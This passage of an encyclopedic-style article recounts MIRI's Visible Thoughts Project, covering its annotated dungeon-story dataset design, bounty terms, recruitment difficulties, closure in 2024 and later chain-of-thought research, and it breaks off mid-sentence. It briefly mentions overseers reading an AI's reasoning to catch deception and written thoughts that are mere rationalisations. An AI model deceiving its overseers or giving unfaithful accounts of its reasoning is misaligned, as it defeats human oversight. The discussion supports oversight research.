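# MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project: the 2021 bounty and why it fell short

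## The idea and the planned experiment

The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to build training data that would teach language models to write out readable reasoning while producing their output. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It opened the project to the public in November 2021 and offered up to $1.2 million for long interactive stories annotated with the storyteller's thoughts. In its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that it was shutting the project down and wrote that neither of its two hopes for it had come true.

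A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The best known in 2021 was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and which could write fluent English on almost any subject. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, was built on such models. The player typed what a character did, and the model wrote what happened next, acting as the dungeon master, the storyteller in a role-playing game. Readers could not tell from the resulting story why the model had turned the plot one way and not another.

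Alignment researchers had reason to care about this because many of their proposals depend on people being able to read an AI's thoughts in some form. MIRI's *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*, posted by then executive director Nate Soares on 30 November 2021, points to a survey by Evan Hubinger and to work by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike. Some plans assume that overseers will inspect a system's reasoning well enough to catch early signs of deception. Others would train the AI's thoughts against human thoughts, which requires the two to be similar enough to compare. These plans require modern neural networks to be able to reason in a form people can read, and whether they can is an empirical question.

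Soares said in the announcement that he did not have much hope in these plans, for "a variety of reasons" that he did not go into. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still wanted to "rush ahead" and find out how far current systems could route their thinking through intermediate steps that a person can read. Someone who doubts these plans can still want to test the assumption they share, since a clear failure would be useful to the people pursuing them and a success would be a reason to doubt them less. MIRI added that proponents of such plans did not necessarily endorse this experiment as a test of their own uncertainties, and it invited them to suggest changes.

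### Why dungeon stories

MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them more understandable. It used "visible thoughts" to mean the dungeon master's written reasoning, which operators and programmers can see but the player cannot. The thoughts had to come before the story text and help produce it, so commentary written afterwards to explain the story's events would not count.

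MIRI gave two reasons for choosing interactive fiction. First, English paragraphs were among the most impressive things AI systems could then produce, so a test on prose would cover one of the models' strongest abilities. Second, an unusually introspective author can say a fair amount about why a story should go one way or another, whereas the thinking behind many other tasks machines had learned is much harder for a person to write down. One reader on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI took comments on the design, questioned whether dungeons were a good starting point, because a dungeon master has to simulate a world, shape a plot and model the player all at once. The reader suggested that a participant with a single clear aim would leave simpler chains of reasoning to learn from.

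The approach differed from interpretability research such as the Circuits work led by Olah, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network are doing. MIRI described its own project as less ambitious, because it would treat the network as a black box and only ask it to produce readable intermediate text, with no constraint on how it arrived at that text. MIRI repeated its long-standing view that Circuits-style work deserved all the money it could productively use. It did not think visible thoughts was the more fruitful approach, but presented it as a separate area where progress might be possible.

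Readers also asked how the project related to work at Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. One answer was that ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, where the AI understands the world in a way that is arbitrarily alien to people. On this account, MIRI doubted that such a method existed and hoped instead to encourage AI systems that thought in human-like ways, which would make the worst case less likely.

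Soares thought it plausible that training on annotated stories would also make models more capable, with better narrative coherence and more consistent fictional worlds. MIRI's policy was to try projects that raised this concern privately first, which it did in mid-2021. It took the project public because the work was going too slowly, other groups were publishing related results, and the likely gain in capability looked modest.

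### One step of a story

MIRI called a complete annotated story a run and divided it into steps. Each step is one exchange between dungeon master and player, with the thoughts attached to it. MIRI's guide for writers splits each step into six parts. The announcement includes a short example story set in a magical academy. Its protagonist has the placeholder name Prota in the thoughts. The story's opening shows what each part is for.

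1. Pre-prompt thoughts. The dungeon master plans what comes next. In the example, the main plot is that zombies are attacking the academy. The dungeon master also notes that this is the start of the story, so the player needs some backstory and a first surprising hint of the attack.
2. The story prompt, which is the passage the player sees. (MIRI calls it simply the "prompt"; it is different from an instruction typed to a language model.) It is Prota's first day. Prota arrived late last night and missed the tour, and is following a roommate, Lior, to breakfast when a shout comes from somewhere in the distance.
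3. Post-prompt thoughts. The dungeon master records details that the story prompt has just fixed, such as Lior's name and the fact that Prota does not know the way around. This part is often empty.
4. The action, which is whatever the player types. Here the player asks what the noise was.
5. Post-action thoughts. The dungeon master works out what the player meant, in this case that Prota is speaking to Lior.
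6. The outcome. The dungeon master restates the action as a line of the story, so that "you" put the question to Lior.

The next step has more interesting pre-prompt thoughts. The dungeon master decides that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive first-year student and Fire mage who, out of sight, has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire. Lior had the tour and can recognise Morven's voice, but he doesn't know about the zombie. He will therefore worry about Morven setting something alight, and will say so frankly because he is on good terms with Prota. The resulting story prompt is three short sentences of dialogue in which Lior names Morven, hopes that the academy is not about to go up in flames, and adds that they have only just got there. A player sees only a throwaway joke, while someone reading the thoughts can see what each character knows and has already learned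 about the zombie.

MIRI distinguished two kinds of thought and named them after Sherlock Holmes's narrator and his author. Watsonian thoughts are about events inside the fictional world, for example that Lior recognises the voice because he has met the other students. Doylist thoughts are about the story as a story, or about the person playing it, for example that the shout is there to introduce the premise. MIRI's guide illustrates the difference with a thief whom Holmes and Watson meet in an alley. Watson would explain the meeting by saying that the thief was on his way back from the pub, while Conan Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue. According to the guide, a good dungeon master typically uses both kinds of thought.

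The announcement put Watsonian thoughts in plain text and Doylist thoughts in parentheses. Square brackets marked facts to keep for the long term, such as a character's name or an item the hero has picked up, and a thought could carry both marks. Curly braces were optional and marked thoughts in which the dungeon master noticed that the story had no clear way forward and needed rethinking. The long-term notes were meant to keep the story consistent, but they could also help the dungeon master interpret the player. In one of the guide's examples, a centaur demands the hero's name and the player does not give the real one. Because an earlier step established that the hero is called Jack, the dungeon master can read the reply as an attempt to hide the name rather than a lapse of memory.

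### The training plan and the two tests

MIRI expected each step to contain about 250 words of thoughts, a story prompt of about 50 words, and an action of 2 to 20 words. A run of around 1,000 steps would be about 300,000 words, which MIRI guessed would take a skilled author two months. That is about 7,000 words per working day, a pace that makes sense only if most of the text is rough thinking written down as it comes, and MIRI did say that the stories had to be coherent but didn't need to be of publishable quality. MIRI planned to collect 10 runs and then about 100 more. It estimated that the larger set would take roughly 30 million words and 20 author-years, and said it might first test with fewer or shorter runs.

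With the data in hand, MIRI meant to retrain a large existing model such as GPT-3 or Google's T5. It proposed to train the model in two modes. In the first, the model takes the recent history of the run and predicts the dungeon master's next thought. In the second, it takes the recent history plus that thought and predicts the story prompt. Both modes would minimise log loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

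loss for thoughts = −log P(next thought | history)

loss for story prompts = −log P(next story prompt | history, thought)

P is the probability the model assigns to the human author's actual text. The loss is zero when P is 1 and grows as P shrinks. Once trained, the system would alternate between the two modes. It would write a thought, write a story prompt based on it, wait for the player's action, add all three to the history and start again.

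The first loss rewards the model for imitating what a human dungeon master would think, not for reporting on its own workings. Any connection between the thoughts and the story has to come from the second loss, which rewards the model for using the thought wherever it helps to predict the story prompt. The quality of the annotations therefore mattered a great deal, because the model would learn to ignore thoughts that had little bearing on what came next.

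MIRI named two signs of success. First, an untrained observer who reads the thoughts should be able to predict how the story will develop in the short run, and sometimes to answer questions about why things happened in it. Second, operators who dislike where the story is going should be able to edit the thoughts and change the story in a predictable way. For example, if someone changed the thought about Lior's frankness so that Lior wanted to keep Prota away from the fighting, Lior's next line should become evasive, while Morven should still be elsewhere, throwing fire at a zombie.

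MIRI guessed that the experiment needed a model that performed at least about as well as GPT-3. It thought it plausible that GPT-3 would be "wholly unable" to use the data, and in that case hoped that GPT-4 or a later model could. The project still lacked a dataset, but computing power was less of a worry because a researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open language models, offered in the comments to train the models for free.

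### Objections to the design

The same researcher thought that MIRI was asking for the wrong dataset. A run came to about 600 pages, but language models of the time could attend to no more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they handled anything longer by cutting it up. At MIRI's figure of 300 words per step, only about five of a run's thousand steps would fit within that limit. Models also tend to overfit when they see similar material repeatedly, so many short and varied scripts should train a better model than a few enormous ones. Short scripts would also be easier to commission, because it is simpler to find 1,000 people who can write 60 pages than 100 people who can write 600, and if a writer gives up halfway, the project loses 30 pages instead of 300.

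Another commenter agreed and recommended starting with something much cheaper. The commenter's group had inserted labels such as titles and web addresses at random points in a model's training text, so that someone could later prompt the model to identify the kind of document it was writing. This worked to some extent, and better in larger models, but the results weren't striking enough for the group to pursue. The commenter added that the benefit of retraining typically grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a small number of short examples should soon show what kind of progress to expect.

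MIRI's side replied that long runs should be easier to write per page than short ones, just as novels are easier per page than short stories. An author with 1,000 steps can take a premise and make things up along the way, while 100 steps of zombies at the academy would probably read like a quest that had barely begun. MIRI would still be "happy, nay, ecstatic" to receive complete and coherent shorter runs, and would pay for them in proportion. This concession satisfied the EleutherAI researcher on that point, but the reply did not answer the technical complaint. A model that sees five steps at a time gets little from the long arc of a 1,000-step story unless something carries the bracketed notes forward, and the announcement did not say what would. The case for long runs rested on later models with longer memories.

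A deeper objection was that a model might predict the thoughts by one mechanism and the story by another, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it produced the story. The reader who raised this compared the project with Ought, a research organisation that was also training AI to predict the thoughts people have while solving a task. Ought had more detailed proposals for making those thoughts help solve the task, for instance by splitting a problem into smaller problems whose answers the system then needs. Others feared that because GPT-3 was poor at common sense, showing sensible-looking thoughts could mislead people into believing it understood far more than it did.

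Defenders of the design had two answers. The first was that the large majority of thoughts in MIRI's format come before the passage they relate to, so the model writes the passage with the thought already in its context. A thought generated after the passage is a rationalisation of it. The second answer was the editing test. If changing a thought changes the story in the expected way, the story depends on that thought, whatever else is happening inside the network.

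The editing test is good evidence that the thoughts affect the story, but weaker evidence that they are complete. The second mode receives the history as well as the thought, so a story prompt can change as expected when someone edits the thought and still depend on the history in ways that no thought records. The test also doesn't cover the first mode, where the model generates the thought. Researchers later studied this question as faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what actually determined its output.

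The human authors could have a similar problem, since they might settle on a good line first and invent the reasons for it afterwards. The two people who wrote MIRI's sample run guarded against this by taking turns, so that neither wrote both a thought and the story prompt that followed from it. If a thought left too much unsaid, the other author noticed at once. One commenter proposed checking for the problem directly by removing the thoughts from a finished run, paying a second team to write new ones, and seeing whether judges could pick out the originals. If the judges could not, a model trained on such data might learn to produce explanations that are convincing but not necessarily true.

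## The payment terms and the search for an organiser

MIRI divided its $1.2 million into two parts. It offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 complete runs it accepted, or $200,000 in all. The other $1 million would go to whoever showed they could produce 100 more. MIRI expected the winner to spend part of that million producing the runs and keep the rest as a prize. If several applicants showed similar ability at about the same time, MIRI might split the money between them.

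MIRI called this a hybrid of a prize and a grant. It was willing to advance promising applicants money, including small salaries and a budget for hiring writers, and would deduct those costs from any prize they later won. Someone who won nothing would apparently not have to pay the money back. MIRI might also release the $1 million before anyone had finished 100 runs if an applicant convinced it that their process would scale. It also offered a limited number of desks at its Berkeley office, some operational help, a first conversation with senior research staff, and weekly check-ins.

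Anyone could send in a run, but people who wanted this support had to apply. Applicants explained the idea in their own words, commented on a run, and wrote four sample steps: two they thought were good, one borderline and one bad. Asking for borderline and bad steps made sense because MIRI hoped writers would infer much of what it wanted from an example, and someone who can write a bad step on purpose has probably understood the example. If an application looked promising, the applicant then had a 20-minute video call.

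MIRI would pay only for runs that met its quality bar. Only Yudkowsky or people he named could decide whether a run did, and MIRI described their decision as entirely unilateral. It therefore strongly advised people to get in touch before spending much time on the work. It also said it planned to report prize awards publicly.

### Looking for someone to run it

MIRI wanted the bounty to produce a dataset and also to help it find people who could lead projects. Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky saw the capacity to carry out projects like this one as "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI". Yudkowsky had a handful of other ideas that Soares thought worth pursuing, but each needed a leader who was a good manager and who understood what made the idea worthwhile well enough to work without Yudkowsky's constant correction. Soares compared this to finding good founders for a company, but thought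 it was harder because founders usually pursue their own ideas, while MIRI needed people who would take to one of its ideas.

MIRI offered a large prize as an experiment in finding organisers. It said it would probably offer a job to anyone who proved good at the work, and that the bounty might be the first of a series. Even if the bounty produced no dataset, MIRI hoped to learn what was wrong with how it looked for executive talent.

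The private attempt of mid-2021 may already have run into this bottleneck. Soares did not say how many people took part or how much they wrote, so it is unclear whether the attempt lacked writers, a manager or both. Its slow progress helped persuade MIRI to go public, even though this might advance AI capabilities. MIRI's policy allowed that risk only if the benefits for alignment were greater.

Readers' responses to the announcement fit MIRI's diagnosis, though they come from only a few people on one forum. Several wanted to write, but hardly any wanted to be in charge. One offered to play the dungeon master for a dollar a step, a twentieth of what MIRI was paying, but doubted that they had the management experience to run the project. Another volunteered to write but said they would probably be ineffective as the project's head. A third thought they could find 10 to 20 capable storytellers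 among role-playing groups and university students, and offered to pass them on to anyone who wanted to scale the project up.

### What the money came to

At MIRI's estimate of 1,000 steps, 300,000 words and two author-months a run, the first ten runs paid

$20,000 ÷ 1,000 steps = $20 a step

$20,000 ÷ 300,000 words ≈ 6.7 cents a word

The larger batch paid half as much per run, since $1 million for 100 runs is $10,000 each. The organiser's share also had to come out of the $1 million. MIRI did not fix that share, so the last row of the table uses one fifth as an illustration.

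| | Per run | Per step | Per word | Per author-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 runs | $20,000 | $20 | 6.7 cents | $10,000 |
| Batch of 100, all of it to writers | $10,000 | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000 |
| Batch of 100, organiser keeps a fifth | $8,000 | $8 | 2.7 cents | $4,000 |

One commenter thought the bounty too small to attract skilled writers. They put the rate at about 3.3 cents a word and said that most publications paid 6 to 10 cents. Their figure is correct for the batch of 100 runs, though writers would earn less if the organiser took a share. But it is too low for the first ten runs, which paid near the bottom of the commenter's 6 to 10 cent range.

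Comparing by the word is also a little unfair to MIRI, because a magazine pays for finished prose, while most of a run consists of rough thoughts. If two months is really enough for a run, $10,000 a month is good money for a freelance writer. But two people who looked closely at the project in 2022 guessed that a run would take at least three months. At three months, the pay falls to about $6,700 a month for the first ten runs and $3,300 for the later ones. Someone who had tried writing some steps also reported that most of the work was in the thoughts.

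The commenter also argued that the format was strange and that the work would not advance a writer's career or let them write what they cared about, as a short story in a magazine might. If so, MIRI had to pay more than the magazines, whatever the exact rate.

### From prizes to piecework

For many writers, the risk of earning nothing probably mattered more than the rate. They might spend months writing 600 pages, then find that MIRI rejected the work or that others had already filled the ten places. One reader called it a lottery. Another, who taught creative writing and had a full-time job, saw little hope of finishing before ten people with more free time. This reader wanted to submit a sample and, in return, get a credible promise of a set payment for completing the run at the same quality by an agreed date. Otherwise, they warned, much of the budget might still be unspent eight months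 later because people like them had held off.

MIRI changed its terms in roughly this direction. In the discussion under the announcement, MIRI's side suggested a non-binding figure of $2,000 each for the first 50 runs of 100 steps, after which it might also want five full-length runs. In an FAQ released in December 2021 and revised in early January, MIRI offered $20 a step for partial runs that met the quality bar, for at least the first 5,000 steps it received. Those 5,000 steps, as many as in the 50 short runs, would come to $100,000, half of the money set aside for the first ten runs. A writer who gave up after 200 good steps would now receive $4,000. MIRI applied these terms to the first partial run it accepted, in January 2022.

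On 14 March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes. Runs started from then on would earn $10 a step, while runs MIRI had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their old rate until they were finished. MIRI did not specify what applied to runs approved between those dates.

A new run of 1,000 steps now earned $10,000, half the original prize. WritersWeekly's listing for freelance writers, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave the length of a step as roughly 250 to 450 words, so the new rate was 2.2 to 4 cents a word. The complaint about magazine rates was therefore correct for new runs, though it had been wrong about the first ten.

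In return, writers took on much less risk. The guide in which MIRI set out the $10 rate also describes a paid trial:

1. A newcomer received $100 for reading the guidelines and submitting 6 to 8 steps, with an outline of the rest of the story that took up less than a page.
2. If the reviewers liked the sample, MIRI paid $50 for 5 more steps and gave more detailed feedback, possibly over several rounds.
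3. If the work was then close enough to what MIRI wanted, the writer got a contract at $10 a step, with payment monthly or after every 100 steps.

The trial paid $150 for 11 to 13 steps, a slightly better rate than the contract's, and a writer could find out whether MIRI liked their work after about 4,000 words. That was close to what the creative writing teacher had asked for. MIRI also advertised well beyond the forums where it had started. *Open Thread 262*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, told readers that good first attempts would earn $100 and might lead to more work.

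MIRI still had sole discretion over which runs were eligible and when to pay for them. Writers also had to let it modify and reuse their work without crediting them.

The new arrangement also returned much of the organiser's job to MIRI. Its reviewers now screened the samples, coached the writers and answered their questions, and the guide for writers warned that the reviewers were already "pretty busy" with submissions. At $10 a step, writers' fees for 100 runs would use up the $1 million and leave nothing to pay a manager. The March 2023 notice did not cancel the $1 million offer, but the guide did not mention the offer.

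### Competition and commercial suppliers

Some readers disliked the contest format. One was put off by its "winner-take-all" structure, particularly for work so well suited to collaboration, and wondered whether MIRI expected cooperation to fail. Yudkowsky replied that the first ten prizes need not all go to one group, that MIRI might ask more than one group to work on the larger dataset, and that cooperation between them would hardly be a problem. But he did not want everyone to band together, produce ten runs and then stop, because much of the point of the first stage was to find executives or groups who could go on to produce 100.

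This resolves the worry about who could receive the money, but not the problem a race creates for an organiser. The creative writing teacher had pointed out that an aspiring manager might promise writers a share of the prize and then be unable to pay them because a rival got there first. The contest therefore made recruiting a team harder for the sort of person MIRI was looking for. To help, volunteers set up a server on Discord, a chat service, where writers and organisers could find each other. MIRI later directed its own writers there.

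Two readers asked whether MIRI had approached Surge AI, a company that finds and manages people to write and label training data, or its competitors about buying the data. One person wondered whether someone could claim the bounty just by ordering the runs from such a firm. The published terms didn't rule this out, since MIRI said it would pay for any satisfactory run.

Two recent graduates spent about half of the summer of 2022 considering whether to found a company that would produce human-written data for alignment research. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers and decided against it, mainly because Surge and in-house teams already met most of the demand. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had used Surge's workers to write prompts that would lead a model to describe someone getting hurt. OpenAI had used Surge to find contractors for WebGPT, a model that answered questions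 by searching the web. Both were fairly happy with the service, so Surge could plausibly have found writers for MIRI too.

It is less clear whether this would have relieved MIRI of the supervision. People at OpenAI told the pair that it was hard to get highly competent workers for consistent amounts of time, and that improving the quality took a lot of the researchers' time, which money alone could not replace. One of them estimated that the WebGPT team spent about 60% of its effort on collecting data. MIRI was trying to spare its senior staff that kind of work. A full run of its task also required months of consistent thinking by the same few people, whereas a WebGPT contractor could answer one question and move on to the next.

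The graduates also considered the Visible Thoughts Project as a first job for their company. They were close to what MIRI had hoped to attract, because they wanted to start an organisation, had grants to explore the idea, and liked the size and ambition of the bounty. They turned it down partly because of the length of the runs, which had also worried the EleutherAI researcher. MIRI told them by email that, in its experience, authors who wrote good steps also didn't mind writing many, and the graduates accepted that they might have overestimated this problem.

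Their other reasons had more to do with the offer. They thought MIRI's plans for using the dataset were vague, and the researchers they interviewed had said that a good dataset generally starts from a clear idea of its use. They were also unwilling to stake a first major project on a bounty whose only criterion was Yudkowsky's judgement. Advances and check-ins reduced that risk, but a founder would still have had to employ writers for months before knowing whether Yudkowsky would accept their work.

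## What was written, what was delivered and why MIRI closed the project

When the two graduates turned the project down in the summer of 2022, other people had been writing for it for about half a year. One volunteer on LessWrong had proposed that three or four people write a run together and split the $20,000, and several readers had tried the format. One of them compared it to playing chess against yourself with a chess manual open, because real players constantly go off script and a lone author has to supply both sides.

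Another reader began by adding thoughts to existing story text. They found this much harder than thinking a scene through, writing the thoughts down and then writing the story prompt that followed. Several people had suggested annotating existing fiction or choose-your-own-adventure books, which looked cheaper than commissioning 600 new pages. If this reader's experience was typical, annotation would have saved less work than it seemed to. The thoughts would also have been rationalisations, which MIRI did not want.

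Some of the writing came from glowfic, online fiction that several people write together by taking turns. One glowfic writer said that a friend had talked them into joining a thread in MIRI's format, and that they valued the chance to take part more or less directly in an alignment project. They also asked how the project had gone over the past year. Whether MIRI accepted or paid for their thread is unknown.

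Writers could learn the format from a sample of about 30 pages. In places, its two authors deliberately had the dungeon master produce nonsense like AI Dungeon's, so that the player could answer with the command "Yo be real" and explain the mistake. One reader guessed that this was meant to teach a model to accept corrections, but worried that it would also teach the model to make the mistakes. Each example of a correction has to include an error, and a neural network learns whatever recurs in its training data.

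### The first accepted run

On 19 January 2022, seven weeks after the announcement, MIRI reported the first partial run that met its quality bar. The run had 266 steps and earned $5,320 at the rate for partial runs. A LessWrong user called Vanilla_cabs had submitted it for a team that was still extending it. MIRI shared a copy as an example for other writers and told them that Vanilla_cabs was willing to advise them for a fee.

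At MIRI's estimate of 300 words a step, the team had written about 80,000 words, as much as a novel. The project needed a great deal more:

266 ÷ 1,000 steps ≈ 27% of one run

266 ÷ 110,000 steps ≈ 0.24% of the 110 runs MIRI wanted

The team's speed is harder to judge, because MIRI did not say when it started or how many people were in it. If it started on the day of the announcement, it wrote about five steps a day, and a later start would mean it wrote faster. At five steps a day, a full run takes a little over six months, and 110 runs would take 28 such teams two years. Vanilla_cabs had at least shown that someone outside MIRI could gather a few writers and produce work that met Yudkowsky's standard. There is no sign that the team grew.

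### Reviewers, a web application and contracts

By 2023, newcomers went through the paid trial in a web application made for the project. If a reviewer did not answer a question within a few days, the newcomer could email the project to have it moved up the queue. Newcomers also had to be able to receive international wire transfers, so MIRI presumably expected some of them to live abroad.

The task had become a little easier. In its guide for writers, MIRI now asked for runs of "a few hundred to a thousand" steps, instead of the announcement's figure of about 1,000. It also explained the format in plainer language and replaced most of the brackets with colours and underlining. The clearer explanation partly addressed the concern of a reader who had warned in 2021 that role-players would struggle to understand the announcement and had offered a simpler version.

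MIRI had hoped to leave the recruiting and reviewing to a prizewinner, and every newcomer took up a reviewer's time before producing anything usable. MIRI never described this as a change of plan, so that reading is an inference from the arrangements. The work may have taken little of its leaders' time. When MIRI closed the project, it thanked "other support staff" as well as writers, and they could have done most of the reviewing without Soares or Yudkowsky.

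### What MIRI received

MIRI said in 2021 that it planned to report prize awards publicly, but the $5,320 is the only publicly recorded payment for a run. There is no public count of finished runs or accepted steps, no released dataset, no report of a model trained on the data, and no total of what the writers earned.

A few remarks suggest that the work went well beyond one partial run. When MIRI cut its rates in March 2023, it exempted "runs" already in full production, so at least two had reached that stage. Its reviewers were busy with submissions around the same time, and in 2024 it thanked "many writers". None of this shows that anyone completed a run.

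It is also unclear why MIRI stopped offering the $20,000 prizes, because MIRI wrote only that the "limited" prizes were no longer available. It may have promised all ten to runs already in production, or ended the offer before all ten were taken.

MIRI's tax filings confirm that the project continued but add little else. MIRI wrote in its filing for 2022 that it had "expanded" the project, according to a partial copy on Intellispect, a website that publishes data on US nonprofits. In its filing for 2023, the text of which is on a similar site, Cause IQ, MIRI listed the project among its research activities. Neither description gives a sum of money for the project. MIRI left the project out of its account of 2024 on the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), the tax form for nonprofits, where it described its research as work on AI governance.

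MIRI's published audited accounts do not have a line for the project either. Payments to writers most likely fall under contract services, which came to $734,266 in 2022 and $1,424,141 in 2023. The project's expansion may not explain the increase, because $254,704 of the 2023 figure was for outreach and $237,166 for management. The remaining $932,271 was for research, and MIRI ran other research that year, including a separate machine learning project.

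These figures do set a ceiling on what the writers earned, but it is far too high to be useful. The 2022 tax filing separates out legal, accounting and investment fees, which leaves $633,725 for all other outside services. Suppose that MIRI spent every dollar of that on steps at $20 each, and every dollar of the 2023 research contracts on steps at $10 each:

$633,725 ÷ $20 ≈ 31,700 steps

$932,271 ÷ $10 ≈ 93,200 steps

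That makes about 125,000 steps, more than the whole dataset MIRI wanted. The accounts therefore fit almost any amount of writing, from a few thousand steps to the full dataset. The evidence that MIRI fell far short is its own statement that its hope for the dataset had not worked out.

### The end of the project

On 12 October 2023 MIRI suspended recruiting new writers and said it would reject anything submitted after that date. It did not give a reason. People who already had contracts could presumably carry on.

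MIRI announced the closure seven months later, in its newsletter of 14 May 2024. It then added a notice of the closure, dated 31 May 2024, to the original announcement. The same notice in the guide for writers is dated 31 May 2023, which must be a mistake, because MIRI was still recruiting writers until October 2023.

Outsiders had heard little about the project by then, partly because MIRI did not publish its newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, a gap that covers most of the time the project was supposedly growing. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described the biggest developments at MIRI since the break but did not mention the project. The next issue announced that the project was over.

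### MIRI's explanation

In explaining the closure, MIRI said it had started the project with two hopes. The first was to build a new type of dataset for training models to show more of their inner workings. Its leaders were pessimistic about solving alignment in time but had found this idea relatively promising, "albeit still a longshot". The second was that the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the data, and that this person, or the process of finding them, would help MIRI start more projects without much oversight from its leaders. MIRI wrote that neither hope had been realised and that machine learning had moved on in the meantime. It added that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that data that would have been useful in 2022 would not necessarily be useful if it arrived more than two years later.

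MIRI almost certainly failed to get the dataset it wanted, but it did not say why. It might have had too few writers, rejected too much of their work, or been unable to review it quickly enough. Readers had blamed the pay, the length of the runs and the risk of earning nothing, but most of them were making predictions in the first weeks and had not worked on the project. The suspension of recruitment is weak evidence against a simple shortage of applicants, since an organisation that only needed more writers would normally keep looking for them. It is more consistent with MIRI getting too little usable text for the effort of reviewing it, or having already decided to wind the project down.

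Lack of money was probably not the problem. MIRI had $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023, and about $10.8 million of that was available for general spending within a year, enough to pay out the whole $1.2 million.

The unfinished dataset doesn't fully explain the lack of a published experiment. MIRI had been open to starting with fewer or shorter runs and had been offered free training, so a few thousand good steps might have been enough for a first test. MIRI may never have had that many, or it may have lost interest before collecting them. It may also have run a test and kept the result private, which would fit its caution about work that could make AI more capable. So the lack of published results is only weak evidence that nobody tried.

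There is better evidence that no organiser came forward. Volunteers on LessWrong mostly offered to write rather than manage, the two graduates declined, and MIRI ended up running the process itself. MIRI found managers during these years, but apparently by ordinary hiring. In April 2024 Stewart reported that Lisa Thiergart now managed its research and Gretta Duleba its communications, and did not connect either of them with the bounty. A month later MIRI still described many of its ambitions as "bottlenecked on executive capacity". Soares had hoped MIRI would learn something from the bounty about its search for such people, but neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have published any such lesson.

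MIRI's priorities had also changed while the project was running, although it did not give this as a reason for the closure. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, replaced Soares as chief executive, which MIRI announced in the same month it stopped recruiting writers. In January 2024, Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had therefore turned in 2023 to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and to explaining the danger to a broad audience. It would still fund some research, but probably as a lower priority.

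MIRI probably closed the project because it now considered other work more important. Pessimism alone cannot explain the closure, because Soares already had little hope in alignment plans when he launched the project. MIRI was more open about its reasoning for a similar decision in June 2024, when it announced that its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical research, would leave and continue independently (MIRI 2024). It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

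MIRI's argument that the data would come too late is a good reason for stopping in 2024, but the original plan had made late delivery likely. MIRI estimated that 100 runs would take 20 author-years. To finish them by the end of 2022, it would have needed about 20 people writing full time from the start of that year, but in January it had one accepted partial run.

The argument is also a little surprising, because in 2021 MIRI had been prepared to wait for a better model than GPT-3. On that view, better models should have made the dataset more useful. MIRI did not say which developments had changed its mind, but the most relevant was that researchers had found ways to get language models to write out their reasoning without annotated dungeon stories.

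## How models came to show their reasoning without the dataset

MIRI wrote in May 2024 that machine learning had moved on. That change began within days of the project's announcement, when a group of researchers, mostly at Google, published a way to train language models to write out their intermediate steps. In January 2022 another Google team got large models to write such steps by showing them a few examples, with no retraining.

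Some hobbyists had found the trick even earlier. The writer Gwern Branwen's "inner monologue (AI)" directory lists several posts from 2020. One user recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Another, apparently on a forum thread for AI Dungeon players, got a model to do arithmetic during a scene with a fictional character.

### Scratchpads and worked examples

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) worked on tasks that language models did badly, such as adding long numbers and predicting a computer program's output. A model asked for 29 + 57 normally has to produce 86 straight away. The researchers trained models to write the working first, in a passage they called a scratchpad. For this sum, the working would show that 9 + 7 = 16, which gives a final digit of 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. As in MIRI's plan, the models learned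 by predicting text that contained the steps.

One of their tests was to evaluate a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 when x is 1. After training on 10,000 examples, a model solved 31.8% of the test problems when it answered directly and 50.7% when it used a scratchpad.

Nobody had to write those 10,000 examples by hand, because a short program can generate the steps for evaluating a polynomial. For the harder task of predicting what Python programs do, Nye and colleagues had a model write about 17,000 new programs, ran them, and recorded what happened at each line. Training on these records raised the share of tasks the scratchpad model solved from 5.1% to 17.3%. MIRI could not have produced its data this way, since no program can calculate why Lior should worry about Morven setting something on fire.

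Wei, Wang and colleagues needed far less data in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples into the prompt, the text typed to a language model. Each example had a question, a few sentences of reasoning (the "chain of thought") and an answer. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM model and from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version of GPT-3. A few hundred words were enough to get useful reasoning out of GPT-3 on maths problems, although MIRI had thought it might be unable to use 30 million words of annotated stories.

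Two of their checks are directly relevant to MIRI's design. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning, which supports MIRI's rule that thoughts must come before the text they relate to. Having the models write a row of dots instead of reasoning did not help either, so the benefit did not come just from extra computation.

Wei and colleagues also noted that writing reasoning by hand costs very little for a prompt but could be prohibitively expensive for retraining a model. MIRI was then paying $20 a step. Wei and colleagues suggested that machine-generated data might avoid this expense.

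### Learning to reason from rewards

The next large advance was reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought before answering. Companies began releasing them after MIRI had closed the project, so they can't be what MIRI meant when it said the field had moved on. In December 2024 a reader commented on MIRI's LessWrong announcement, noting that models with visible thoughts now existed but doubting that training on synthetic thought-annotated texts had produced them.

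A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method, which makes it possible to check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward:

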